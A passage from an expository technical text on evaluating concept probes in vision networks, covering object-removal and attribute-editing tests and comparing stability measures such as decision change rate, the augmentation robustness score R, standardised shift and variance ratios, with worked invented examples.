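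*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, make mistakes of this sort, often reporting a removed essential part as visible. Its small dataset is meant to show that the problem exists, not to rank models.

The mask for removing an object should be a little wide, so that no part of the horse survives, whereas the mask for pasting it onto a new background should be a little tight, to leave the old background behind. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), for example, enlarges the mask by 20% before erasing the object with an inpainting model called LaMa. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also widens the mask, and it leaves out difficult cases such as objects that cover more than 20% of the picture or overlap with others. Those limits make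 the edits cleaner but exclude close-ups.

Filling the gap left by a removed object can bring the concept back. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because a model may have learned to complete a flower by adding an insect. They covered the gap with a repeated strip of background instead. *SmartEraser* (2025) notes that new objects still occasionally appear when inpainting models fill a gap. When Bersch and colleagues tried automatic removal, it often left pieces of the object or duplicated textures, so a person chose each area to erase, repeated the filling where necessary and inspected the result.

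A horse also leaves traces outside its outline, such as a shadow or reflection. To compare removal tools, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) had people rate 100 edited frames on whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone, and whether the rest of the picture was intact. The same questions can be used to check images for a probe test. Even when the fill is clean, its size and shape can hint at what was removed. Xiao and colleagues trained a model only on objects against black backgrounds. It still reached about 23% accuracy on pictures with the object covered, twice chance, apparently because the covered area showed how large the object had been.

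Removing an object also requires a control for the editing itself. COOCo provides one by erasing an object and then generating another of the same kind in its place. If the horse probe's score returns to about its original level with the new horse, the inpainting probably didn't cause the earlier drop. A simpler control is to erase a patch of grass the same size as the horse and check that the score hardly changes.

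### Putting the two tests together

With both edits, the researcher can compare four pictures: the horse in the pasture, the horse on the new background, the pasture without the horse, and the new background without the horse. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.

| | Pasture | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Horse present | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Horse absent | 1.2 | −1.5 |

Adding the horse raises the probe's score by 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 in the pasture and by 0.8 − (−1.5) = 2.3 in the office, or 2.05 on average. Changing the office to a pasture raises the score by 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 with the horse and by 1.2 − (−1.5) = 2.7 without it, or 2.45 on average. The probe therefore responds to both, but more to the pasture.

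The verdicts alone show much less. The probe correctly detects the horse against both backgrounds, so replacing the background reveals no error. The only wrong verdict is for the empty pasture, which scores 1.2.

The difference between the two averages, 2.45 − 2.05 = 0.4, equals the score of the empty pasture minus the score of the horse in the office (1.2 − 0.8), because the other two scores cancel out. The comparison depends on the two pictures that are hardest to edit well. Leftover pieces of horse would raise the score of the empty pasture, and a bad cut could lower the score of the horse in the office. Both flaws would make the pasture look more important than it is. A lead of 0.4 on one set of four pictures would be weak evidence, so the researcher should average over many horses and scenes.

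The result also depends on the office. An office may contain things that count against "horse", such as desks, so the 2.45 may reflect both the pasture raising the score and the office lowering it. Adding a street and a plain gray background shows whether the pasture raises the score compared with most scenes or the office gives an unusually low one.

### Changing one attribute of an object

Background replacement doesn't help when the misleading cue is part of the same object as the concept. A probe for "blue crown" (the crown is the top of a bird's head) might respond to the blue jay's other features instead. To test for that, the researcher has to change the crown and keep the rest of the bird.

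Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built *SUB*, a large benchmark of this kind with 38,400 synthetic images of 33 bird species. Each image shows a bird with one attribute that its species doesn't normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given only a text prompt for such a bird, the image generator often draws an ordinary blue jay. So they generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird for which the new attribute is easy to draw. In the early steps, they averaged the two pictures wherever these were similar, which carried the attribute over to the blue jay, and then gradually let the pictures separate.

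They made 500 images for each species-attribute pair, used a vision-language model to check each one for the attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable attributes and pairs.

The benchmark tests concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of concepts and then use only that list to name the class. Their concept predictions can fail in the same way as those of probes on a frozen network. The table shows how often several versions of these models predicted the new attribute, which is in the picture, and how often they predicted the old one, which is not. The last column gives their accuracy for the same kinds of attribute on real bird photographs.

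| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, parts trained independently | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained jointly | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate model for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

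The two models with the best accuracy on real photographs predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. They seem to have identified the species and predicted its usual attributes. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, reflected the change better in its predictions, although its accuracy on real photographs was far lower.

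Every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% that Bader and colleagues give as chance. They stress this result, but the comparison is too simple, because a model that rarely reports any attribute will be below 50% whatever it has learned. The separate models are the clearest example, since they almost never reported either attribute. The gap between the first two columns is more informative. It is about 33 points for the concept embedding model, 0 for the separate models and negative for the other two.

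General vision-language models also did poorly. When they had to choose one attribute from a group, the best of the six picked the new one 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models picked the old attribute in 18 to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as guessing would.

The high scores for people make it unlikely that the attributes were hard to see. Some of the drop from real photographs could still come from the images being synthetic. Generated birds with their usual attributes would control for this, just as pasting a horse onto a second pasture controls for the effect of pasting.

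## What a stable concept score looks like and how to measure it

Suppose a researcher mirrors 200 photographs, half of them with a horse, and runs both versions of each through a "horse" probe. If the probe detects horses, nearly all its classifications should stay the same, both for photographs with a horse and for those without. The scores will still change a little, because almost any edit to an image alters the activations, but they should change much less than the gap between typical scores with and without a horse. They should also rise about as often as they fall. If an edit lowers the score of nearly every horse photograph, the probe is probably responding to something that the edit affects.

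Even a good probe will classify some images differently after augmentation. If an image scores 0.05, a tiny change can push its score below the threshold of zero. That is less worrying than an image of a horse whose score falls from 3 to −1, so the researcher needs to measure how far the scores move as well as how many classifications change.

### The score should stay put and the map should move

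A linear probe also shows where in the image its score comes from. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split the score into one contribution per grid position:

map(h,w) = Σ_c v(c,h,w) · z(c,h,w) + b / (H × W)

H and W are the numbers of rows and columns, so each position gets an equal share of the bias and the contributions sum exactly to the concept score. Overlaying the map on the photograph shows which areas count as evidence for "horse".

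The score measures whether a horse is present, so it should be invariant, or stay the same, when the photograph is mirrored. The map shows where the horse is, so it should be equivariant: a bright patch on the left should move to the right. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) draw this distinction for explanations of neural networks in general. They expect lists of present concepts to be invariant and heat maps of important pixels to be equivariant.

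Their equivariance score can be applied to the concept map. The researcher computes the map of the mirrored image, mirrors the map of the original image, and compares the two:

equivariance = average cosine between map(T(x)) and T(map(x))

A cosine of 1 means that the two maps have the same pattern. The cosine doesn't measure overall strength, so a map whose values are all halved still gets a 1, and the researcher has to check the score separately. A large bias also pushes the cosine towards 1, because it adds the same amount to every position in both maps. Leaving the bias out of the comparison avoids this.

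A probe's score can be stable even when its map is not. Crabbé and van der Schaar show an example in which a network gives a T-shirt image exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but a common heat-map method explains the two predictions differently. Something similar could happen with a concept probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often respond to the upper corners of the image, possibly because they detect sky there. If a probe responds to sky in the upper left corner, and a photograph has sky on both sides, mirroring the photograph will hardly change the score, but the bright patch in the map will stay on the left instead of moving to the right.

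How well the two conditions hold depends partly on the form of the probe. If mirroring the photograph exactly mirrored every channel, a pooled probe would meet both conditions perfectly, since it uses the same weight at every position. A flattened probe would not, because its weights stay in place while the activations move. Real networks only approximate this mirroring. A channel that responds to left-facing heads may stop responding when the horse is mirrored, while another channel for right-facing heads becomes active. The pooled score then stays the same only if the probe gives both channels similar weights.

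The map is also coarse. On a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so shifting the image by 10 pixels has no exact equivalent in the map. Mirroring is the easiest change to check this way because mirroring the image corresponds to mirroring the map.

Crabbé and van der Schaar define their scores for symmetry groups, which are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as quarter turns. Some changes do not fit this framework. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related family of measures and lists scaling and background changes among the cases that those measures cannot handle. A researcher can still compare concept scores before and after such changes, since this only requires pairs of images.

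### Why the score can depend on the size of the object

Cropping and rescaling can change the score of a probe that sums over positions, even if they leave the horse intact. Suppose each grid position on the horse adds 0.3 to the score, each position off the horse subtracts 0.05, and the bias is 0. These numbers are invented, but the last two sizes roughly match the earlier crop example, in which the horse grew from 18% to 34% of the picture.

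| Positions covered by the horse, out of 49 | From the horse | From the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.20 | −2.25 | −1.05 |
| 9 | +2.70 | −2.00 | +0.70 |
| 17 | +5.10 | −1.60 | +3.50 |

Enlarging the horse from 9 positions to 17 raises the score by 2.8, and shrinking it to 4 changes the verdict to "absent". The probe responds to every part of the horse in the same way at all three sizes, so these changes come only from the number of positions the horse covers.

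Averaging over the positions instead of summing doesn't help, because it divides every score by the same 49. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel:

concept score = Σ_c α(c) · max_{h,w} z(c,h,w) + b

If a channel's strongest response to the horse stays the same, the number of positions the horse covers no longer matters. They expect this to make probes insensitive to position and size, but did not test it. A larger horse also shows more detail, which may activate other channels, so some dependence on size is likely to remain.

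For a probe that sums, an object mask helps separate the effect of size from other effects. The researcher averages the concept map over only the positions the horse covers. In the example, this average is 0.3 at all three sizes, so the change in the score comes entirely from the horse's size. If the average also fell, the probe would be responding less strongly to the horse itself.

### Decision change rate

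The simplest measure is the share of images whose verdict differs before and after the change:

decision change rate = images whose verdict changes / all images tested

The decision change rate is the measure closest to what a user of the probe would notice. It needs no labels and has the same meaning for any probe at any layer. For a single concept, it is closely related to Crabbé and van der Schaar's invariance score, which is the average share of verdicts that stay the same. However, they average over a whole symmetry group, which always includes the transformation that leaves the image unchanged. The group for mirroring has only two members, so a probe that changed every verdict when images were mirrored would have a decision change rate of 100% but still get an invariance score of 0.5.

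Comparing accuracy before and after the augmentation can't replace measuring the decision change rate, because verdicts that become wrong are offset by verdicts that become right. Suppose that, out of 200 verdicts, 12 go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, but the decision change rate is 11%. Where labels are available, the researcher should also report the rate separately for images with and without the concept. This shows whether adding noise, for example, makes a horse probe miss horses or detect them in empty fields, which are different problems.

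The main weakness of the decision change rate is that it misses score changes that don't cross the threshold. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose not to use verdicts for this reason. A probability can fall from nearly 1.0 to just above 0.5, from near certainty to almost an even chance, and the verdict will still be "present". The rate also depends on how many test images score near the threshold, so the same probe can look more stable on easy images.

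How stable a model looks can depend on whether you measure its predictions or its internal representation. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a concept bottleneck model with a standard classifier on altered images. The bottleneck model's class predictions were less robust than the classifier's, but its internal concept representation changed comparatively little, even when up to 10 concepts were deliberately flipped. The alterations did not preserve the concepts, so these results don't test whether a concept score is stable, but they do show that it is risky to infer one kind of stability from the other.

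### Raw score change and its direction

To measure movement directly, the researcher subtracts one score from the other:

raw score change = |score(T(x)) − score(x)|

The bars denote absolute value, so rises and falls don't cancel when the researcher averages over images. The bias is the same in both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

This measure detects the fall in confidence that the verdicts don't show, but its scale varies between probes. Even with the CAV scaled to length one, activations can be much larger at one layer than at another, so an average movement of 0.4 may be trivial for one probe and serious for another.

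Dropping the sign also hides the direction, so the researcher should compute the average with the sign kept:

drift = average of score(T(x)) − score(x)

It is best to measure drift, the average change in score, separately for images with and without the concept. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of horse images and other images, and grayscale conversion lowers the horse scores by 0.4 on average and raises the others by 0.4. The drift over all images is zero, although the two groups have moved 0.8 closer together. If both groups fall by 0.4 instead, the gap between them stays the same, but the original threshold is now 0.4 too high.

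A small drift can arise by chance. If the movements are roughly bell-shaped around zero and their average size is 0.4, their standard deviation is about 0.5. For 100 images, the drift has a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, so a drift within about 0.1 of zero is compatible with no consistent direction.

### The augmentation robustness score

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wanted a measure of movement with fixed limits. Their score, R, starts from the change in the activations:

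Δz = f(x) − f(T(x))

Here f(x) stands for the activations of the original image at the chosen layer and f(T(x)) for those of the changed one. Because the probe is linear, the raw score change is simply the size of the dot product of the CAV and Δz:

|score(x) − score(T(x))| = |v · Δz|

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a dot product can be. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

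v · Δz = ‖v‖ × ‖Δz‖ × cos θ

The double bars denote length. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, and the CAV has length one, so:

|v · Δz| ≤ ‖Δz‖

The score therefore can't move further than the activations themselves. Dividing the left side by the right gives a number between 0 and 1, which is the absolute cosine between the CAV and the change in activations. R averages this over N images and subtracts the result from one:

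R = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i |v · Δz_i| / ‖Δz_i‖

For example, the two-dimensional CAV (0.6, 0.8) has length one. If an image change moves the activations by (4, −3), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The activations have moved a distance of 5, but at right angles to the CAV, so the score stays the same and R is 1. If they move by (3, 4), the dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. All of the movement is along the CAV, so R is 0. If they move by (5, 0), the dot product is 3, which is 3/5 of the distance moved, so R is 0.4.

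R shows whether an image change shifts the activations mainly along the probe's direction or mainly in other directions. It doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so it is easier to compare across layers than the raw score change.

But dividing by ‖Δz‖ also removes information about how far the score moved. Suppose one change moves the activations by a distance of 2 and another by 40, both with an absolute cosine of 0.05. R is 0.95 in both cases, but the concept score moves by 0.1 in the first and 2.0 in the second. If horses typically score 2, the second movement can cancel the evidence for a horse. Conversely, very faint noise might move the activations by only 0.01, all of it along the CAV, which would give an R of 0 for a negligible movement. Reporting the average ‖Δz‖ next to R makes such cases visible. If the activations do not change at all, R is undefined because the ratio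 is 0/0, although the probe is perfectly stable.

R also depends on whether the researcher treats a pooled probe as a list of 2,048 channel weights applied to the sums or as a full-size CAV that repeats each weight at all 49 positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the full-size form, in which ‖Δz‖ includes activations that only moved from one position to another. These movements don't affect a pooled score, but they increase the denominator, so R is never lower than it would be for the channel sums and may be much higher for mirrored images. The full-size form is the right choice for comparing a pooled probe with a flattened one, because both are then divided by the same ‖Δz‖.

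Even a random direction in a space with so many dimensions gets an R close to 1, so a high R is not impressive on its own.

### Standardised shift

The most useful yardstick for a movement is the difference that the concept itself makes to the score. The standardised shift is:

standardised shift = average |score(T(x)) − score(x)| / (mean score with the concept − mean score without it)

Consider two invented probes for the same concept:

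| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the concept | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Mean score without the concept | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gap between the means | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Average movement after the change | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Standardised shift | 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.10 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 |

Probe B is less stable than probe A, even though its scores move only half as far as A's. The augmentation moves B's scores by a third of the difference between its scores for images with and without a horse, compared with a tenth for A.

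The practical difference is larger than it appears from these two figures. An image with A's average horse score has to fall by 2.0 before the verdict changes, which is five times A's average movement. For B, the score only has to fall by 0.3, which is 1.5 times B's average movement. If the movements follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance of a fall that large is about 1 in 30,000 for A and about 1 in 9 for B.

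The standardised shift does not depend on the scale of the CAV, because multiplying the CAV by any positive number multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount. It also includes the information that R discards, because its numerator is the average of ‖Δz‖ × |cos θ|.

Kvinge and colleagues apply the same idea to a network's whole internal representation. They measure how far an image's representation is from its average over all rotations, then divide this by the average distance between different images. They used rotated handwritten digits to compare ordinary networks with networks designed to handle rotation. By one similarity measure, the specially designed networks were more invariant before the division and less invariant after it, so the ranking reversed as it does for A and B. They suggest this may be because the ordinary networks place different images further apart.

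The gap should come from held-out images, because training scores would make the gap look wider and the probe look more stable than they are. If the gap on held-out images is close to zero, the standardised shift becomes very large or even negative. The probe then does not detect the concept well enough for its stability to matter.

Like any average, the standardised shift can hide rare but large failures. Probe A would get the same 0.10 if 95 of 100 images did not move and the other five moved by 8. Reporting the movement that only 5% of images exceed, divided by the same gap, would distinguish a probe whose scores always move slightly from one that occasionally fails badly. The standardised shift also does not account for how widely the scores spread within each group. If two probes have the same gap and average movement, the one with more images near the threshold will change more verdicts.

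### The ratio of two variances

A researcher who makes several versions of each image can compare two sources of variation. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, arrange the values of one activation in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The same table works for a concept score. The scores here are invented:

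| | Original | Mirrored | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a pasture | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Horse in a stable | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Empty field | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Kitchen | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The variance within a row shows how much the transformations move the score of one image. The four row variances are 0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03, with an average of 0.045. The variance within a column shows how much the score differs between images that have undergone the same transformation. The three column variances are about 5.79, 5.91 and 5.21, with an average of 5.64. The measure is the ratio of the two averages:

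variance ratio = average row variance / average column variance = 0.045 / 5.64 ≈ 0.008

A ratio of 0 means that the score is perfectly invariant. Below 1, the score varies less between transformed versions of an image than between different images, and above 1 it varies more. Quiroga and colleagues stress that the value is only relative. A ratio of 0.5, for instance, means that the variance between images is twice the variance between versions, but there is no theoretical basis for deciding whether that is stable enough. If an activation never changes, they call it dead and assign it a ratio of 1 so that it doesn't count as invariant. If it varies between transformations but not between images, the ratio is infinite.

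Variances are squared, so a ratio of 0.008 makes the score look more stable than it is. Its square root is about 0.09, which is close to the standardised shift of 0.07 for the same table. Squaring also gives large movements extra weight, which helps expose rare failures.

The variance ratio needs no labels and treats the original image like any other version. Its main weakness is that, without labels, the column variance also includes differences between images that have nothing to do with horses. A probe whose score mostly follows the brightness of the scene can therefore have a large column variance and a low ratio. If pictures with and without horses are equally bright, the standardised shift would be large for that probe, because the gap between the two groups would be small.

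Quiroga and colleagues note that the variance suits values that cluster around a single centre. The scores of a good concept probe form two clusters, one for each group. For values that don't cluster around a single centre, they offer a version of the measure that replaces each variance with the average distance between all pairs of values. This version has the same structure and is interpreted the same way, and with ordinary distances it doesn't square the differences.

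Neither version of the ratio shows whether the movements share a direction. To test this, Quiroga and colleagues propose an analysis of variance, which checks whether several groups have the same mean, with one group per transformation. On concept scores, this test would miss all but very large drifts, because most of the spread in every column comes from the difference between horses and kitchens. Subtracting each image's original score first, as the drift formula does, removes that spread and makes a consistent movement much easier to detect.

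### The ratio of firing rates

An older measure accounts for probes that are stable only because they always give the same answer. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) argue that a good feature detector must be robust, meaning it keeps responding to its feature when the input changes, and selective, meaning it doesn't respond when the feature is absent. They test individual units of a network and count a unit as firing when its value exceeds a threshold.

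The threshold is chosen so that the unit fires on 1% of random inputs, which is its global firing rate. The local firing rate is measured on transformed versions of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. It is the share of those versions on which the unit still fires.

firing-rate ratio = local firing rate / global firing rate

For a horse probe, the researcher would set the threshold so that 1% of random images score above it, then change the highest-scoring images. If 60% of the changed versions still score above the threshold, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, out of a maximum of 100. A probe that fired on everything would have local and global rates of 100%, so its ratio would be only 1, even though its decision change rate would be a perfect 0%.

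The measure tests only the strongest responses, so it does not show whether a typical horse is still detected after the change or whether the change creates false detections in empty fields. Like the decision change rate, it counts only threshold crossings. A selective probe may also be detecting the wrong concept, since a pasture detector may fire on few images too.

Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the choice of 1%. This is a problem for common concepts. If 20% of the images contain a car, a threshold that only 1% of images exceed excludes at least 95% of the car images. Raising the global rate to 20% would include more of them, but it would also cap the ratio at 1 / 0.20 = 5, so ratios are comparable only at the same global rate.

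### Overlap between sets of concepts

Researchers often run many probes on the same image and present the concepts found as a description of it. The stability of the whole description can be measured with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts found both before and after the change divided by the number found in at least one of the two versions:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of concepts found in the original image, and B is the set found in the changed image. Suppose the probes find "horse", "grass", "fence" and "tree" in a photograph, and "horse", "grass", "tree" and "dog" after the researcher adds noise. Three concepts appear in both sets and five appear in at least one, so the Jaccard index J is 3/5 = 0.6.

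Concepts that are absent both times don't count toward J. This matters when there are many probes and most concepts are absent from most pictures. In the example, two of the 148 verdicts changed ("fence" and "dog"), so the decision change rate is only 1.4%. But a reader will notice that one of the four listed concepts has been replaced, and J reflects that better.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses this measure to compare the concepts a model finds in clean images with those it finds in versions damaged by noise, blur or simulated weather. Before comparing two models, the paper adjusts the threshold of one so that both find the same number of concepts on average. Otherwise, the model that finds more concepts would have an advantage, because larger sets overlap more by chance. For example, a model that marks every concept as present in every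 image gets a perfect J of 1.

J doesn't show which concept is unstable, so a researcher who finds a low value still has to look at the individual probes. A concept that narrowly misses the threshold also lowers J as much as one whose score collapses. If neither version contains any concept, J is 0/0, and the researcher has to decide in advance whether to exclude such images or count them as a perfect match. Both sets should include only concepts that the change preserves, so a grayscale test should leave out "red".

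## Why a probe can look robust without detecting the concept

A "horse" probe with a large enough bias classifies every image as "horse present". Its decision change rate is 0% for mirroring, noise, new backgrounds and any other augmentation, even though it can't tell whether an image contains a horse. This failure is easy to detect by measuring accuracy on a balanced test set, where the probe scores 50%.

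The augmentation robustness score, R, ignores the bias, so it depends only on the direction of the constant probe's weights. (If the weights are all zero, they have no direction and R is undefined.) But R has a similar problem, because in a space with many dimensions it is close to 1 for almost any direction.

### What R a random direction gets

If a flattened probe's weights are random, its R is one minus the average absolute cosine between a random direction and the activation change Δz. This average follows from geometry alone, so the figures below are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

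Choose the coordinate axes so that Δz lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the CAV. The CAV has length one, so its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them. Each squared coordinate therefore averages 1/d. When d is large, the first coordinate follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average absolute value of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so:

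average |cos| ≈ √(2 / (πd))

chance level of R ≈ 1 − √(2 / (πd))

For the ResNet50 layer with 100,352 activations, the average cosine is about 0.0025 and the chance level of R is about 0.9975. These figures assume the standard 224-pixel input because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not state their input size. A slightly larger input with an 8 by 8 grid would raise the chance level only to 0.9978.

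A random pooled probe has only 2,048 independent weights, each repeated at 49 positions. With Δs for the change in the channel sums, the average becomes:

average |cos| ≈ √(2 / (π × 2,048)) × ‖Δs‖ / (7 × ‖Δz‖)

The last fraction lies between 0 and 1. If every channel changes by the same amount at all positions, the fraction is 1, the average cosine is about 0.018 and R is 0.982. If the changes cancel out in the sums, as they would if mirroring the photograph exactly mirrored every channel, the fraction is 0 and R is 1. The chance level for a pooled probe therefore lies between 0.982 and 1, depending on the image change.

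Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe their R values as high, but their averages for flattened probes range from 0.908 to 0.996, all below the 0.9975 of a random direction. They report no random baseline for R. They note that most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but only when discussing the similarity between CAVs.

### Why a trained probe can fall below chance

A random direction is stable because it lies almost entirely along directions in which activations hardly vary. A trained CAV has to lie along directions in which activations differ between images, and changing an image tends to move its activations along some of those same directions.

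If logistic regression starts from zero weights, each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of each training image's activations to the CAV, so the finished CAV is a weighted sum of those activations. With 100 training images, it lies in a space of at most 100 dimensions, however many activations the layer has.

If an image change moved the activations entirely within that small space, in a direction unrelated to the concept, the formula with d = 100 would give an average cosine of 0.08 and an R of 0.92. Only part of a real change will lie in the space, so an R between 0.92 and 0.9975 is unsurprising even for a CAV with no particular weakness. Of the 20 published averages for flattened probes, 19 fall in this range. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some of those probes were trained in other ways.

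Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues offer a related explanation. They observe that R tends to be lower when the CAVs for different concepts are similar. They think such CAVs lie in crowded regions of activation space, where an image change interferes with more of what they encode. One exception in their table is the flattened probes trained to match object outlines, which have the most similar CAVs of any flattened probes (average cosine 0.34) but also the highest R for all four changes.

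An R of 0.94 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Differences between probes can still be informative if the layer, the images and the changes are the same. Comparing 1 − R makes these differences easier to see, because R values of 0.94 and 0.99 look close, but the average cosine is six times as large at 0.94.

Even this comparison can mislead, because adding random numbers to a probe's weights can raise its R. Suppose a CAV has an R of 0.94, and a random direction of the same length is added to it before the result is scaled back to length one. The random part hardly responds to horses or to the image change, so this mainly divides both responses by √2, and R rises to about 0.96. The standardised shift stays about the same because its numerator and denominator shrink together.

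### When R ranks changes in the wrong order

R leaves out the size of the activation change, so it can also rank image changes in the wrong order of severity. The table uses invented numbers and a gap of 4.0 between the mean scores with and without the concept.

| Image change | Length of Δz | Absolute cosine | R | Score movement | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 5% |
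| New background | 40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Grayscale | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 25% |

Grayscale has the worst R, but the new background moves the score twice as far. A researcher who relied on R would wrongly investigate grayscale first.

The problem is smaller when two probes at the same layer are tested on the same images, because ‖Δz‖ is then the same for both probes on every image. It is most serious in comparisons between different image changes, layers or networks.

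One remedy is to compare the movement with a meaningful reference. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, did this for whole networks. They stretched images slightly and smoothly, by about one pixel, and also added random noise that changed the pixels by the same overall amount. Their index is:

relative stability = typical squared output change from stretching / typical squared output change from noise

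The lower the ratio, the less sensitive the network is to stretching compared with noise. The ratio was near 1 in untrained networks and usually fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks after training. Across 15 architectures on a standard set of small images, the ratio correlated strongly with test error (0.97 on logarithmic scales).

Petrini and colleagues also measured the response to stretching alone, divided by how much the output varies between test images. That measure keeps the magnitude of the response, but it correlated much more weakly with performance. More accurate networks were more sensitive to noise, but they responded less to stretching relative to noise. These results concern complete classifiers, and the same correlation may not hold for probes, but they are a good reason not to reward low sensitivity by itself. The index also works poorly for large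 changes such as mirroring, because noise that alters the pixels as much as mirroring does could hide the horse.

### Random directions and shuffled labels as controls

The simplest control is to run the stability test on random directions. The researcher draws every weight from a bell curve, scales the weight vector to length one and computes R on the same images. For a pooled probe, the researcher draws one weight per channel and repeats it at all positions. One draw is not enough because R varies between draws. In the worst case, where a change moves every image's activations in the same direction, about one in 20 random flattened probes would have an R below 0.994. A hundred draws show the typical R and its spread.

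Random directions also provide a chance level for the decision change rate, once the researcher sets each bias so that about half the images score above zero. That chance level is usually far below 50%. If the scores before and after the change follow bell curves with a correlation of r, and the threshold is at the mean, then:

share of verdicts that change = arccos(r) / π

At a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of verdicts change. A probe that keeps 90% of its verdicts may therefore do so only because the augmentations barely change the network's activations.

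A stricter control is a probe trained in the same way on the same images, but with the "horse" and "no horse" labels shuffled at random. This adapts the control that Hewitt and Liang used for language models. The shuffled probe is a weighted sum of the same activations as the real one, so it also tends to point in directions along which the activations vary between images. Training 20 or more shuffled probes takes little compute because the network has to process the images only once.

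Suppose the real probe has an R of 0.955. If the shuffled probes range from 0.93 to 0.96, the real probe's stability is within the range that shuffled labels produce. If they range from 0.90 to 0.92, the real labels have made the direction more stable than the images and training method would by themselves.

Being more stable than every shuffled probe doesn't show that a probe's direction represents horses, because a pasture detector may be that stable too. A false-positive probe, trained without any horses, is a better control for this possibility. If it is as stable as the ordinary probe, the ordinary probe's stability may come from the surroundings.

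### Comparing with changes that remove the concept

A horse probe should move little when the horse stays and a lot when it goes. Pairs of images with and without the horse, made by object removal, let the researcher compute the same cosine for both cases:

response ratio = average |cos| for concept-changing pairs / average |cos| for concept-preserving pairs

Three invented flattened probes show why the ratio is more informative than R:

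| Probe | Average cosine, horse kept | R | Average cosine, horse removed | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Pasture probe | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Horse probe | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 5 |

R ranks these probes in exactly the wrong order. The ratio distinguishes the horse probe from the others. For a flattened probe, the ratio's chance level is about 1 regardless of the number of dimensions. For pooled probes, the researcher has to measure the chance level with random pooled directions, because even a random pooled probe can have a ratio above 1. This happens because the effect of mirroring largely cancels out in the channel sums, while the effect of removing a horse usually doesn't.

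The researcher should also check whether the score rises or falls, since removing a horse should lower it. If the score rises as often as it falls, the probe is responding to the edit itself rather than to the horse's absence.

Replacing the cosines with raw score movements restores the magnitude. It also corrects a weakness of the standardised shift, which divides by the score gap between two groups of different photographs and so includes the effect of any cue that separates them. Suppose horse photographs score 4.0 higher on average than other photographs, but erasing the horse from its pasture lowers the score by only 0.8. If noise moves the score by 0.4, the standardised shift is 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.10, which looks small. Relative to the effect of erasing the horse, the movement is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

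### Testing only where the probe responds

A probe can also look stable because most test images don't contain its concept. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) point out that a neuron that is inactive both before and after a transformation is invariant only because its feature is missing. They therefore measure invariance only on images that activate the neuron before or after the transformation.

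For a rare concept, the decision change rate can depend heavily on which images are counted. For example, a probe might detect all 20 horse photographs in a set of 1,000 and nothing else, then detect only 12 of them after the researcher adds noise. Its decision changes on 8 images, so the rate is 0.8% over all 1,000 images and 40% over the 20 where the probe responded before or after the noise was added.

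For neurons, whose values are never negative, Zaidi and colleagues use a graded measure for each image:

invariance = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

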